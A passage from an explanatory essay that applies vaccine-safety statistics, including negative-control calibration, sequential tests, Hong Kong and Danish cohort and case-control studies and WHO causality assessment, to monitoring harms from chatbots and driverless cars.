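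For example, suppose that the negative controls have an average ratio of 1.2, and that about two-thirds of them lie between 0.8 and 1.8. (These numbers are invented.) On a logarithmic scale, that is an average error of 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 25 cases of Bell's palsy gave a ratio of 2.2, whose logarithm is 0.78, with a standard error from chance of about 0.2. Without calibration, the result is 0.78/0.2, or 3.9 standard errors above no effect. With calibration it is:

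(0.78 − 0.18) / √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 1.3

That is below the 1.64 needed for a one-sided test at 5%. The 25 cases would no longer be a signal, because the method often produces ratios nearly as high for diseases unrelated to the vaccine.

Calibration assumes that the error for the suspected harm resembles the errors for the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming there is no error. The correction also makes real harms easier to miss. It may be better to choose a less biased comparison than to correct a poor one. In the same data, a method that compared people with themselves at other times gave false alarms for only 4.3% of the negative controls before any correction.

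### An experiment with myocarditis reports

Some of the researchers who proposed aggregated reporting for AI had earlier tried to find signals without a background rate for the disease. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. If young men are 8% of vaccinated people but send 40% of the reports of a disease, they differ from other vaccinated people in some way.

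Their preferred version of the test works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect to profit only if the group's share of the reports is more than, say, twice its share of the people. The test flags the group if the stake ever reaches 290. When there is no expected profit, the chance of that is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false flag is therefore at most 10%, however often someone checks.

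Suppose a group makes up 8% of vaccinated people, so twice its share is 16%. A gambler who bets the maximum the method allows multiplies the stake by 1.84 when a report comes from the group and by 0.84 when it doesn't. If half of the reports come from the group, the stake passes 290 after about 26 reports. The real test starts with small bets and adjusts their size based on the results, so it would usually need more reports.

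Dai and colleagues ran this test on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccines, in the order they arrived. The 29 groups were combinations of age and sex.

| Threshold for over-representation | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Boys aged 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | after 61 reports (23 March 2021) | after 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 times | after 69 reports (28 March) | after 259 reports (11 May) |
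| 3 times | after 80 reports (5 April) | after 302 reports (15 May) |

Young men were at higher risk, so the test found the right groups with few reports. But Dai and colleagues selected reports that mentioned myocarditis because they already knew the answer. They suggest that published case reports might have prompted an administrator to make the same selection in 2021.

An administrator could also have run the test on every disease on a watch list. Li and colleagues studied 15 conditions, including myocarditis, which they took largely from lists that the FDA and the Brighton Collaboration had prepared for COVID-19 vaccines. Testing 15 conditions in 29 groups makes 435 tests, so the stake would have to reach 4,350 instead of 290 to keep the same overall error rate. In the invented example, that takes about 39 reports instead of 26. The delay is modest, so having to choose the disease in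 advance is a smaller weakness than it seems, at least for harms that somebody has thought to list.

The assumptions about who reports are harder to satisfy. Dai and colleagues show that a group's true risk is at least β/b times the average if its share of reports is at least β times its share of the population and its members report the same amount of harm at most b times as readily as average. With a threshold β of 2 and a b of 1.25, a flagged group has at least 1.6 times the average risk. If b could be 2, the flag would not show that the group's risk was above average. For the vaccine data, they assumed that no group sends in mistaken reports at more than twice the overall reporting rate, which the reports can't confirm.

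The test also finds groups that are over-represented in the reports, which isn't the same as finding harm from the vaccine. If a vaccine tripled everyone's risk of myocarditis, each group's share of the reports would stay the same and the test would find nothing. The test could also flag a group with a high natural rate even if the vaccine were harmless. Li and colleagues found that myocarditis and pericarditis were more common in men before any COVID-19 vaccine existed. Someone would still have to compare the rate in a flagged group with that group's background rate.

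Dai and colleagues then tried the method on mortgage decisions, which are closer to the decisions AI systems make. They took 183,000 rejected applications to three large US lenders and simulated which applicants would complain. They wanted to find groups in which an unusually large share of applicants were turned down despite having healthy finances. At a threshold of 1.2, the betting test needed an average of about 400 to 640 complaints to flag its first group. At 1.8, it needed from 4,600 to more than 16,000, depending on who complained.

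Who complained also affected which groups the tests flagged. In one simulation, applicants with worse finances were more likely to complain. A faster but less reliable version of the test, with a threshold of 1.6, then flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05 times the norm. These groups were over-represented among the complaints, but they had been treated hardly any worse than others.

### Suicides among chatbot users

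An observed-versus-expected calculation for chatbots and suicide is easy to start. The World Health Organization's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* (2025) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, which is about 9 per 100,000 people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If they died by suicide at the world rate, the expected number would be:

1.2 billion × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

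That is about 2,100 a week, even if the company's products had no effect on anyone. So a news report that someone used ChatGPT shortly before dying by suicide is not surprising in itself, although the conversation may show that the chatbot contributed to the death.

Nobody knows the observed number of suicides among users, because OpenAI's logs don't record which users have died and death certificates don't record chatbot use. Dividing the few public cases by the expected 108,000 would misleadingly suggest that chatbots prevent nearly all suicides among users.

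The expected number is uncertain too, because users may differ from the world's population in several ways:

- Young children seldom use chatbots and very seldom die by suicide, so the rate among users should be somewhat higher than the rate among everyone.
- National rates vary widely. The US rate is about 14 per 100,000, and applying it to all users would give 168,000 deaths a year.
- People who are lonely or in distress may turn to a chatbot more often. On the other hand, people who are too ill or too poor to go online are missing.
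- The weekly users are not a fixed group. Someone may begin using a chatbot during a crisis, or stop.

These differences are much larger than the harm a monitor would be looking for. If chatbots caused 1,000 additional suicides a year among these users, the total would rise by less than 1%. The main obstacle to detecting that rise is error in the background rate. An error of 1% would be as large as the harm, and the two rates above differ by more than 50%. Chance matters less, since a count of 108,000 varies by only about 330 by chance. Even a complete list of deaths would not help much without a far better comparison group.

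Negative controls could show how good a comparison group is. If volunteers agreed to link their chatbot use to their medical records, researchers could compare heavy and light users for appendicitis or hereditary diseases as well as for self-harm. If heavy users appeared to have 30% more appendicitis, a 30% excess of self-harm would be weak evidence that chatbot use causes self-harm. Suitable controls might be hard to find, because heavy chatbot use could affect sleep, exercise and willingness to see a doctor, which could in turn affect the recorded rates of many illnesses.

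Dai and colleagues' method does not require a suicide rate. If teenagers were 8% of a chatbot's users and the subject of 30% of the reports about self-harm, the test would soon flag them. But a teenager's death probably attracts more attention than an older person's, and parents may be more likely than other relatives to search a phone and file a complaint. These differences in reporting could easily make the ratio b 3 or 4, in which case the flag would prove nothing. Providers would also have to know their users' ages, and the reports must concern one system with a known set of users. Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues of AI accidents because they don't meet this last requirement.

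### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A provider can tell a signal from coincidence much more easily when it compares two versions of a model. Suppose a classifier flagged 11.5 dangerous replies per million conversations with the old version, measured over a long period. If it flags 25 in the first million conversations with the new version, the statistic is again 5.9, and the provider has a signal within hours or days. Both numbers come from the same logs, as Li and colleagues recommend for vaccines.

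The comparison fails if the provider updates the classifier at the same time as the model, or if the new version attracts different users. Negative controls are easy to find, because the provider can count conversations on subjects that the update should not have affected, such as users' first messages about bereavement. If those conversations have also doubled, the users have probably changed.

Providers need sequential tests at least as much as vaccine investigators do, because they can check hundreds of measures every hour. Checking 200 measures once with an uncorrected 5% test produces 10 false alarms on average, and staff who receive that many every hour will soon stop reading them.

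### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars suit the observed-versus-expected method better than any other widely used AI system. Their mileage is known, and police and insurers have counted crashes by human drivers for decades, which provides a background rate. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

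Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes for every 1,000 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The human background rate would have to be more than five times too high to cancel that difference. Waymo's result would therefore still hold despite errors that would make a calculation about suicide useless.

But Waymo did the analysis itself and chose which human driving to compare against. Human crash rates depend on the city, the type of road, the weather and the time of day, so the figure is reliable only if the analysis adjusts for them well. People also fail to report many minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report its own to regulators, so analysts must estimate how many human crashes are missing. Outsiders can check part of the work because the crash reports are public, but they depend on Waymo for much of the detail about where and when its cars drove.

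A negative control might help here as well. A car hit from behind while waiting at a red light has usually done little to cause the crash. If Waymo's cars were hit this way far less often than human-driven cars in the same places, that would suggest the comparison favours Waymo for reasons unrelated to how well its cars drive. The control would be imperfect, since a car that brakes abruptly may be hit just after it stops.

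Even 270 million miles is too short a distance to measure a reduction in deaths reliably. US traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to cause about 3 deaths over that distance, or somewhat fewer on slow city streets. With 3 expected, chance alone would produce no deaths 5% of the time and one or two deaths 37% of the time. To show that its cars reduce deaths by as much as they reduce injuries, Waymo will need several times the mileage, and it may have changed its software many times by then.

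## Testing whether the product causes the harm

When monitoring finds a signal, the vaccine may have caused the extra cases, or the people who received it may have been more likely to get the disease anyway. To separate these explanations, investigators compare vaccinated people with others who are as similar to them as possible. AI providers have the same problem with their users, but they can also randomly assign users to different versions of the product, which vaccine investigators usually cannot do after licensing.

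### Three study designs

A cohort study follows a defined group of people and compares how often the vaccinated and unvaccinated members fall ill, as investigators do with the Vaccine Safety Datalink. This avoids the uneven reporting that distorts VAERS, but vaccinated and unvaccinated people may still differ in other ways that affect their health. Investigators can adjust only for the differences they have recorded, such as age.

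In a nested case-control study, investigators take the members of a cohort who fell ill, match each with a few similar members who had not, and look back to see who in each group had been vaccinated. Because the cases and controls come from the same cohort, the design avoids the bias that arises when controls come from a different population. Matching removes differences in age, sex and date, but unrecorded differences remain, as in a cohort study. The main advantage is that investigators need detailed histories for only a few people per case.

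In a self-controlled case series, each person is compared with themselves at other times. Suppose that 60 people develop Bell's palsy in a year during which each has one dose of a vaccine. If 12 fall ill in the 42 days after the dose and 48 in the other 323 days, the ratio of the two rates is:

(12/42) / (48/323) = 1.9

Sex, genes, chronic illness and a habit of avoiding doctors are the same in both periods, so they cancel out even if nobody has recorded them. In the Catalan records described earlier, doctors recorded a third of the expected number of Bell's palsy cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine. When *Association between covid-19 vaccination, SARS-CoV-2 infection, and risk of immune mediated neurological events* compared Catalan patients with themselves, most of this apparent protection disappeared, and the ratio for the second week after the dose was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.60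 to 1.33).

The design fails when the illness affects the exposure. *Neurological complications after first dose of COVID-19 vaccines and SARS-CoV-2 infection* found that hospital admissions for Bell's palsy were 33 times as frequent as usual on the day of a positive COVID-19 test, 5.8 times in the following week and 2.2 times in the week after that. Hospitals probably tested patients on arrival, so on the first day the illness led to the test. A similar error occurs if people who have just been ill postpone vaccination, because fewer cases then fall shortly before a dose and the period after it looks worse by comparison. The design also works poorly for harms that develop over years, because there is no later period in which the risk has returned to normal.

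### Bell's palsy after CoronaVac

Hong Kong offered its residents a choice between CoronaVac and the Pfizer-BioNTech mRNA vaccine from early 2021, and its public hospitals keep linked electronic records. *Bell's palsy following vaccination with mRNA (BNT162b2) and inactivated (CoronaVac) SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* (Wan, Chui and colleagues, 2022) covers the first ten weeks of the vaccination programme. By 4 May, 451,939 people had received a first dose of CoronaVac, and doctors had reported 28 confirmed cases of Bell's palsy among them.

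Adjusted for age, that was 66.9 cases per 100,000 person-years, or 41.5 more than in the general population. Over the 42-day risk window, the excess is:

41.5 × 42/365 = 4.8 extra cases per 100,000 people vaccinated

The central estimate is 1 extra case per 21,000 people given CoronaVac, or about 4.8 per 100,000 (confidence interval about 1.3 to 8.2). At that rate, a trial that gave the vaccine to 10,000 people would have produced about half an extra case on average.

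This comparison sets cases reported after vaccination against a background rate from hospital records, and doctors watching for side effects may find more cases among vaccinated people. The nested case-control part of the study identifies cases the same way in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Wan and colleagues matched 298 people with Bell's palsy to 1,181 controls by age, sex, date and whether they were inpatients or outpatients. MIMS's *Inactivated SARS-CoV-2 vaccine significantly associated with increased risk of Bell's palsy* gives the numbers vaccinated, and subtracting these from the totals gives the last column.

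| | CoronaVac | mRNA vaccine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Bell's palsy | 28 | 14 | 256 |
| Controls | 53 | 31 | 1,097 |

The odds of having had CoronaVac rather than no vaccine were 28 to 256 among the patients and 53 to 1,097 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.3. For a disease this rare, that means the vaccinated people had about 2.3 times the risk. After adjustment for other differences, Wan and colleagues put the ratio at 2.385 (1.415 to 4.022).

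For the mRNA vaccine, the adjusted ratio was 1.755, but the interval of 0.886 to 3.477 included 1, so the study found no clear increase but could not rule one out. With more data, the same research group reported a ratio of 1.543 (1.123 to 2.121) in *Messenger RNA coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) vaccination with BNT162b2 increased risk*. The estimate was slightly lower, but the interval now excluded 1, which made chance an unlikely explanation. The risk was concentrated in the two weeks after the second dose, for which the case-control method gave a ratio of 2.3 and a self-controlled analysis gave 2.4. Agreement between two designs with different weaknesses is better evidence of cause than a larger study using either one alone.

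Studies elsewhere have been less consistent about the mRNA vaccines. *Peripheral Nervous System Adverse Events after the Administration of mRNA Vaccines* pooled several studies and found a ratio of 1.36 compared with unvaccinated people, but both self-controlled studies above found no increase after a first Pfizer dose.

### A comparison without unvaccinated people

*Adverse events of special interest and mortality following vaccination* (Wong, Lau and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger cohort study based on Hong Kong's records. It compared the two vaccines with each other in 2.3 million vaccinated adults up to September 2021.

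People who chose CoronaVac were on average ten years older and had more chronic illness. To correct for this, Wong and colleagues used each person's age, medical history and medicines to estimate their probability of choosing the vaccine they received. They then weighted each person by the inverse of that probability. For example, a healthy 30-year-old who chose CoronaVac, and had a 25% chance of doing so, would count as four people. After weighting, the groups closely resembled each other on everything in the records.

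| Dose | Bell's palsy cases within 21 days (CoronaVac / mRNA) | Cases per 100,000 person-years (CoronaVac / mRNA) | Ratio after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37 / 22 | 67 / 30 | 1.95 (1.12 to 3.41) |
| Second | 24 / 34 | 51 / 53 | 0.88 (0.51 to 1.51) |

The ratio of 1.95 means that Bell's palsy was more common after a first dose of CoronaVac than after a first dose of the mRNA vaccine. It can't show how much either vaccine raises the risk compared with not being vaccinated. The ratio of 0.88 after the second dose is just as ambiguous, because it could appear whether both vaccines were harmless or both doubled the risk.

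Hong Kong's background rate of Bell's palsy is about 27 per 100,000 people a year, according to Scimex's *Benefits of COVID-19 vaccines far outweigh very rare risk of Bell's palsy*. The unweighted rate was close to that after a first mRNA dose, but nearly double it after a second dose of either vaccine. This fits the later finding about second mRNA doses, and suggests that the difference between the vaccines disappeared because the rate after the mRNA vaccine had risen. But this evidence is weak, because the background rate comes from a different analysis and the vaccinated people were not representative of the city's population.

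The cohort also overlaps with the earlier study in place, period and probably many of the patients, so it isn't independent confirmation. Wong and colleagues compared the vaccines on 20 separate conditions after the first dose, so about one would have differed significantly by chance. Three did, including Bell's palsy, which was already under suspicion. CoronaVac seems likely to cause a few cases of Bell's palsy, but nearly all of this evidence comes from one city, and Wan and colleagues asked for studies in other regions.

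### One or two cases of low platelets

Even a careful controlled study can produce a result based on very little evidence. O'Leary, Glanz and colleagues (2012), in *The risk of immune thrombocytopenic purpura after vaccination in children and adolescents*, looked for a disorder in which the immune system destroys platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. They searched the records of 1.8 million children in five US healthcare organisations and confirmed 197 cases by reading the notes of every suspected one. They compared the disorder's rate in the 42 days after each vaccine with its rate at other times.

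Children aged 7 to 17 had a significantly higher risk after hepatitis A vaccine. But the increases the study found in older children, after this and two other vaccines, were each based on only one or two cases. When two cases occur, the average over repeated studies could be anything from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirty-fold range. The study also tested many combinations of vaccine and age group, which made it more likely that some would show a significant increase by chance. Younger children showed no increase after hepatitis A vaccine.

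O'Leary and colleagues asked for further investigation. A later systematic review, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, nevertheless rated the link in older children as "moderate evidence". The Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Thrombocytopenia or Immune Thrombocytopenic Purpura?* (2023) concludes that vaccines containing measles virus are the only routine US vaccines shown to cause the disorder. Several studies have found that they cause about 1 to 3 additional cases per 100,000 doses. The hepatitis A finding has no comparable support and is best regarded as a signal.

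### Aluminium and slow harms

Claims that aluminium adjuvants cause autism, asthma or autoimmune disease are harder to test than a link with Bell's palsy. The suspected harms would take years to appear, so comparing a child's health soon after vaccination with the same child's health at other times is of little use. In many countries almost every child receives several vaccines containing aluminium, and the few unvaccinated children available for comparison tend to come from unusual families.

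Researchers at Denmark's public health institute got round this by comparing doses. Their paper, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2025, covers 1,224,176 children born between 1997 and 2018. The American College of Physicians' *Aluminum exposure from childhood vaccines not linked to increased risk* explains that the study used changes over time in the vaccines' aluminium content. How much aluminium a child received therefore depended partly on the year of birth and less on the parents' decisions. According to Epocrates, the researchers added up the aluminium each child had received from vaccines by age two and followed the children through age five, looking for 50 conditions.

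The results are hazard ratios, which compare rates of new diagnoses. In the Danish study, each ratio shows the effect of one additional milligram of aluminium, about twice the amount in an adult dose of Havrix. The table also includes two earlier US studies, as summarised in *Aluminium adjuvants in vaccines and potential health effects*, a systematic review in the *BMJ* (Doyon-Plourde, Chong and colleagues, 2026).

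| Condition | Country | Children | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | Denmark | 1,224,176 | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.97) |
| Asthma | Denmark | 1,224,176 | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98) |
| Autoimmune disorders | Denmark | 1,224,176 | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) |
| Persistent asthma, children with eczema | US | 326,991 in both asthma groups | 1.26 (1.07 to 1.49) |
| Persistent asthma, children without eczema | US | 326,991 in both asthma groups | 1.19 (1.14 to 1.25) |
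| Type 1 diabetes | US | 584,171 | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.99) |

The table's ratios below 1 for autism and diabetes more likely reflect slight differences between children who receive all their vaccines on time and those who miss some than any protection from aluminium. Parents may, for instance, postpone doses when a child is unwell or developing slowly. Hardly anyone believes that aluminium protects against either condition, so the ratios give a rough idea of how far off such studies can be when there is no effect. An error of 7% in the Danish study could conceal a harm of about the same size. To conceal a 20% increase in autism, the bias would have to be about 22%.

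The US study found a statistically significant increase in asthma. But the increase wasn't consistently significant when the investigators looked only at fully vaccinated or breastfed children, and they attributed it partly to differences they had not measured. The Danish study, with nearly four times as many children, found no increase. That makes a causal link unlikely, though the two studies covered different vaccines and defined asthma differently.

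### Objections to the Danish study

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, demanded that the journal retract the Danish paper. One of his objections concerns its supplementary data. The Defender's *Danish Researcher Responds to RFK Jr.'s Call to Retract*, published by a group that campaigns against vaccines, reports that children who had received a large amount of aluminium had a significantly higher risk of neurodevelopmental disorders than those who had received a moderate amount. The journal added to the confusion by first posting an out-of-date version of those data, as FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr. Cherry-Picks and Misuses Data on Aluminum-Containing Vaccines* (2025) recounts.

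Anders Hviid, who co-wrote the paper, replied that none of the criticisms was substantive and denied any deceit. The comparison Kennedy picked out is real, but it is one of many. With 50 conditions, each additional comparison of dose groups would give two or three significant results by chance alone. If aluminium caused these disorders, the risk should rise with dose across the whole range, but on average it fell. A test in another country's records would settle the question better than further argument about these records.

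Critics also objected that the study had no unvaccinated group. Hviid replied that such a group was impractical because 98% of Danish children are vaccinated, according to Particle News' *Annals of Internal Medicine Rejects Retraction of Danish Vaccine Aluminum Study*. This is a fair defence of the design, but a study that compares doses would still miss a harm that even the smallest dose triggers and larger doses do not make worse. There is no particular reason to expect such a harm from aluminium.

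Other limitations are less contentious. ContagionLive's *Danish Study Finds No Increased Risk From Aluminum Containing Childhood Vaccines* notes that the researchers relied on diagnoses in national registers and did not read individual medical records. Many children with attention deficit disorder or milder autism have no diagnosis by the age of five. The paper concludes that its results are "incompatible with moderate to large relative increases in risk" (quoted in Rheum Live, 2025) but can't exclude small ones, particularly for rarer conditions. The journal's editor, Christine Laine, saw "no reason for retraction", according to BioSpace's *Medical Journal Refuses to Retract Vaccine Study Despite RFK Jr.'s Criticism*.

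### Muscle lesions and skin nodules

Of the 59 studies in the *BMJ* review, 37 are case series, which describe patients without a comparison group. Two of the harms they report show when such evidence can be convincing.

The weaker case concerns macrophagic myofasciitis, a lesion in which immune cells, sometimes containing aluminium, collect in a muscle. Twelve case series describe 210 people with it, three-quarters of them in three French series. About 93% had received a vaccine containing aluminium, and nearly all had muscle pain, joint pain or weakness. But doctors found the lesions by sampling the shoulder muscle, where vaccines are injected, and they sampled it because the patients had these symptoms. Nobody examined the shoulders of vaccinated people who felt well, so the lesion may simply mark where a vaccine was injected.

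One French study came closer to a comparison by examining 130 people with chronic pain, all of whom had received an aluminium-containing vaccine in the previous ten years. Only 42 had the lesion. The other 88 had the same symptoms and had received about as many such injections (2.7 on average, against 3.2). Doyon-Plourde and colleagues rate the evidence that the lesions cause illness as very low.

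Itchy lumps at the injection site also came to light through case series, mostly in Scandinavia, but other evidence points to aluminium as well. In a large Swedish study, skin tests showed an aluminium allergy in 77% of the affected children, compared with 8% of their symptom-free siblings who had received the same vaccines. Pathologists found aluminium in 15 of 25 lumps they examined. Most lumps appeared after the third dose, as one would expect if earlier doses had sensitised the immune system.

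The lumps affect fewer than 1% of children after vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The Swedish study counted 745 cases among about 76,000 children. The lumps can itch for years, but 86% of the affected children had recovered fully after a median of 6.6 years. Doyon-Plourde and colleagues judged these reactions "consistent with a causal association", and found no support for a link between aluminium in vaccines and any serious or long-term illness.

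Very little of this evidence concerns inactivated-virus vaccines specifically. The review includes two trials that compared Havrix with an aluminium-free hepatitis A vaccine, but only to study headaches. An influenza vaccine trial with 160 adults was also about headaches. Some of the people with muscle lesions or lumps had received a hepatitis A vaccine, often along with other vaccines. The review lists no study of the vaccines against Japanese encephalitis, tick-borne encephalitis or COVID-19. Several of the childhood combination vaccines contain killed poliovirus, but they also contain bacterial proteins, and the studies can't separate the effects.

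Applying the Danish results to Havrix or CoronaVac therefore assumes that aluminium has the same effect whatever it is mixed with. This assumption is reasonable for claims about aluminium itself, since the salts are the same and the amounts similar, but it would not hold for a reaction that needs both the salt and a particular virus. Bell's palsy after CoronaVac could conceivably be such a reaction, and Wong and colleagues suggest investigating how both ingredients affect the immune system.

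### What AI providers could test by random assignment

A provider with two versions of a model can give each user one of them at random and compare what happens to the two groups. The groups will be alike in age, loneliness, illness and everything else, recorded or not, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Providers already compare versions this way to learn which one people prefer.

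Assigning each user to a version is better than assigning each conversation, because a harm may build up over many conversations with the same person. For slow harms, each user would have to keep the same version for months. That is awkward for a provider that replaces its models every few weeks, though it could exempt a small group of users from each change.

Random assignment removes bias but doesn't make rare harms more common. The earlier formula for the size of a vaccine trial gives the number of people or conversations each group would need. The hospital rate is invented, but 14 per 100,000 is the US suicide rate.

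| Harm | Rate with the old version | Increase to detect | Size of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous reply | 10 per million conversations | 20% | 43 million conversations |
| Hospital visit for self-harm | 200 per 100,000 people a year | 10% | 820,000 people for a year |
| Suicide | 14 per 100,000 people a year | 10% | 12 million people for a year |
| Suicide | 14 per 100,000 people a year | 1% | 1.1 billion people for a year |

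A large provider could do the first of these within days, although it would need somewhat more conversations than the table shows, because several may come from the same user. It could find enough people for the second and third, but would also need to know what happened to them. The last isn't feasible, so a chatbot could cause hundreds of deaths a year without any experiment detecting them in the total.

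The same method can test individual features, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations or a reminder to take a break. But once a provider has good reason to think one version is more dangerous, it shouldn't give that version to anyone just to get a clearer result.

The best-known experiment of this kind on mental health is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. After four weeks, the differences between the assigned groups were fairly small and mixed. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

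However, participants chose how much to use it, so randomisation doesn't protect that finding from confounding. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, the same gap as in the Hong Kong comparison of two vaccines. It could show whether voice was better or worse than text, but not whether either was worse than no chatbot. With 981 participants, a severe harm affecting 1 person in 400 could easily have failed to appear.

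### Why heavy users differ before they start

Someone who spends four hours a day talking to a chatbot may do so because of insomnia, unemployment, bereavement or an illness that keeps them at home. All of these also affect mental health. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and no effect on self-harm. 100,000 of them were already in distress and have a 1% risk of self-harm in a year, while the rest have a 0.1% risk. Distress makes people more likely to become heavy users, so 40% of the distressed users do, compared with 10% of the others.

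| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Already in distress | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Others | 90,000 | 810,000 |
| Cases of self-harm in a year | 490 | 1,410 |
| Cases per 1,000 users | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Even if a chatbot caused no self-harm, its heavy users could harm themselves 2.3 times as often as others, about the same ratio as for Bell's palsy after CoronaVac. Comparing amounts of use would be equally misleading, because the most distressed people might use the chatbot the most. In the Danish study, by contrast, the amount of aluminium a child received depended largely on decisions unrelated to the child's health.

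An investigator who knew which users were in distress could compare heavy and light users within each row and would find no difference. But distress has to be measured before people start using the chatbot. If the chatbot causes distress, and distress leads to self-harm, adjusting for distress measured later would hide the harm.

Comparing users with themselves at other times would remove the effect of long-standing loneliness or illness, but not the effect of a sudden crisis that leads to a night of conversation and then a hospital admission the next day. As with the COVID-19 tests, the problem would have started before the exposure. This method also has no later period to compare for a user who dies.

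### Updates, staggered releases and health records

A model update gives investigators something closer to a vaccination date, and the simplest study compares the same users before and after it. But everyone usually gets the update on the same day. People are vaccinated on different dates, so investigators can separate the effect of a dose from that of a holiday or a news story. If a provider updates its model for everybody on 1 September, it can't easily distinguish the update's effects from those of the start of the school year.

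A staggered release would solve much of this. The provider could divide its users into ten groups at random and update one group each week. If dangerous conversations increase in each group just after its own update, and not in the groups still waiting, an outside event is unlikely to be the cause. The order must be random, because the early groups will differ from the later ones if paying customers or one country always go first. A staggered release also limits the damage, since the provider can stop early if something goes wrong. It helps less with harms that are slow to appear, because after ten weeks nobody is left on the old version for comparison.

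Past updates could serve as natural experiments, somewhat as changes in the Danish vaccines did. Users don't choose which model is the default when they sign up, so a researcher could compare people who joined shortly before a major change with those who joined shortly after, as long as the change itself had not attracted a different kind of user.

To study illness as well as conversations, researchers would need to link chatbot accounts to health records. Hong Kong's investigators used identity card numbers to link vaccinations to health records, but a chatbot account may have only an email address, and several people may share the account. Volunteers who agree to the link should preferably join the study before anyone has come to harm.

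The nested case-control design would expose far fewer private conversations. Wan and colleagues needed the vaccination histories of only 1,479 people to study an entire city. A similar study of chatbots could take the volunteers who went to hospital for self-harm, match each to four others of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, and examine only their conversations. The reviewers shouldn't know who went to hospital, or they may read more into those people's conversations. The provider should supply complete logs that stop before the date of the hospital visit, since conversations about the visit would reveal who went.

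Matching can't account for everything that leads people to use chatbots heavily, so it would help to combine linked records with some random assignment. A provider could randomly choose half the volunteers to see a reminder to take a break, then compare hospital visits in the two halves. Random assignment would make it possible to test whether showing the reminder prevents harm without assuming anything about why people use the chatbot. Most people would ignore the reminder, though. If only one person in ten responded, the difference would be about a tenth as large as if everyone did, and the study would need roughly 100 times as many volunteers to detect it.

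## Judging whether one particular harm was caused by the product

A controlled study can show that a vaccine causes extra cases of a disease without showing which patients would otherwise have stayed well. Patients, families and courts usually want an answer about one person. Investigators can estimate how likely the vaccine is to have caused that person's illness, but can seldom be certain. The same is true of most harms that follow the use of a chatbot.

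### From a raised rate to one patient

Wan and colleagues found that people who had CoronaVac in Hong Kong had about 2.4 times the usual risk of Bell's palsy. For every 2.4 cases among vaccinated people, 1 would have happened anyway and the vaccine added 1.4. If RR is the relative risk (the risk with the vaccine divided by the risk without it), the probability that the vaccine caused a vaccinated person's illness is:

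(RR − 1) / RR = 1.4 / 2.4 = 58%

The vaccine therefore caused about 16 of the 28 cases in the study, but the calculation can't show which ones. The confidence interval for the relative risk, 1.4 to 4.0, corresponds to probabilities from 29% to 75%.

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and the formula gives a probability above 50% when the relative risk is above 2. A court that applied this test mechanically would compensate all 28 patients, including the 12 who would have fallen ill anyway. If the relative risk had been 1.9, the probability would have been 47% and it would have compensated none of them.

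The formula gives a wrong answer if something other than the product raised the rate. In the earlier invented example, heavy users of a harmless chatbot harmed themselves 2.3 times as often as light users because many of the heavy users were already in distress. The formula would attribute 57% of their cases to the chatbot, when the true figure is zero.

It also gives an average that may not apply to any individual. Suppose the 12 coincidental cases of Bell's palsy were spread evenly over the six weeks after vaccination, while all 16 caused cases came in the first two. Those two weeks would have 20 cases, 80% of them caused by the vaccine, and the remaining four weeks would have 8, none of them caused by it.

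The formula can mislead in the opposite direction when a product harms some people and helps others. If a chatbot talked 20 people out of suicide and drove 20 others to it, the total number of suicides would not change and the formula would give zero, although the chatbot had caused 20 deaths. Something similar happens when a product only brings an illness forward. Vaccination may make Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy, start earlier in children whose genes would have led to it anyway. Over several years, vaccinated and unvaccinated children would have the same number of cases.

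### The World Health Organization's procedure

The standard method for assessing a single case is in WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019). It separates the question "Can it?", which population studies answer, from "Did it?", which concerns one patient. Ideally an independent committee of doctors and other specialists does the work, in four steps:

1. Eligibility. The committee confirms that the vaccination came before the illness and that the diagnosis meets a case definition. It then writes down one question about one vaccine and one diagnosis, such as "Has vaccine D caused meningitis?" If the patient had two vaccines, it assesses each separately.
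2. Checklist. Members answer 20 questions with "yes", "no", "unknown" or "not applicable". The questions cover other causes, known links with the vaccine or the way someone gave it, evidence against a link, and the patient's history.
3. Algorithm. A flowchart takes the committee through those four subjects in order. Strong evidence of another cause points to coincidence. A known link points to the vaccine if the illness began within the risk window. Strong evidence against a link points back to coincidence. If none of these applies, the patient's history and the background rate decide.
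4. Classification. The committee chooses one of four outcomes and writes down its reasons.

| Outcome | When the committee chooses it |
|---|---|
| Consistent with a causal link | The vaccine itself, a manufacturing defect, a mistake in giving it or stress about the injection explains the illness |
| Indeterminate | The timing fits but too little is known about whether the vaccine can cause the illness, or the evidence points both ways |
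| Inconsistent with a causal link | Something else explains the illness |
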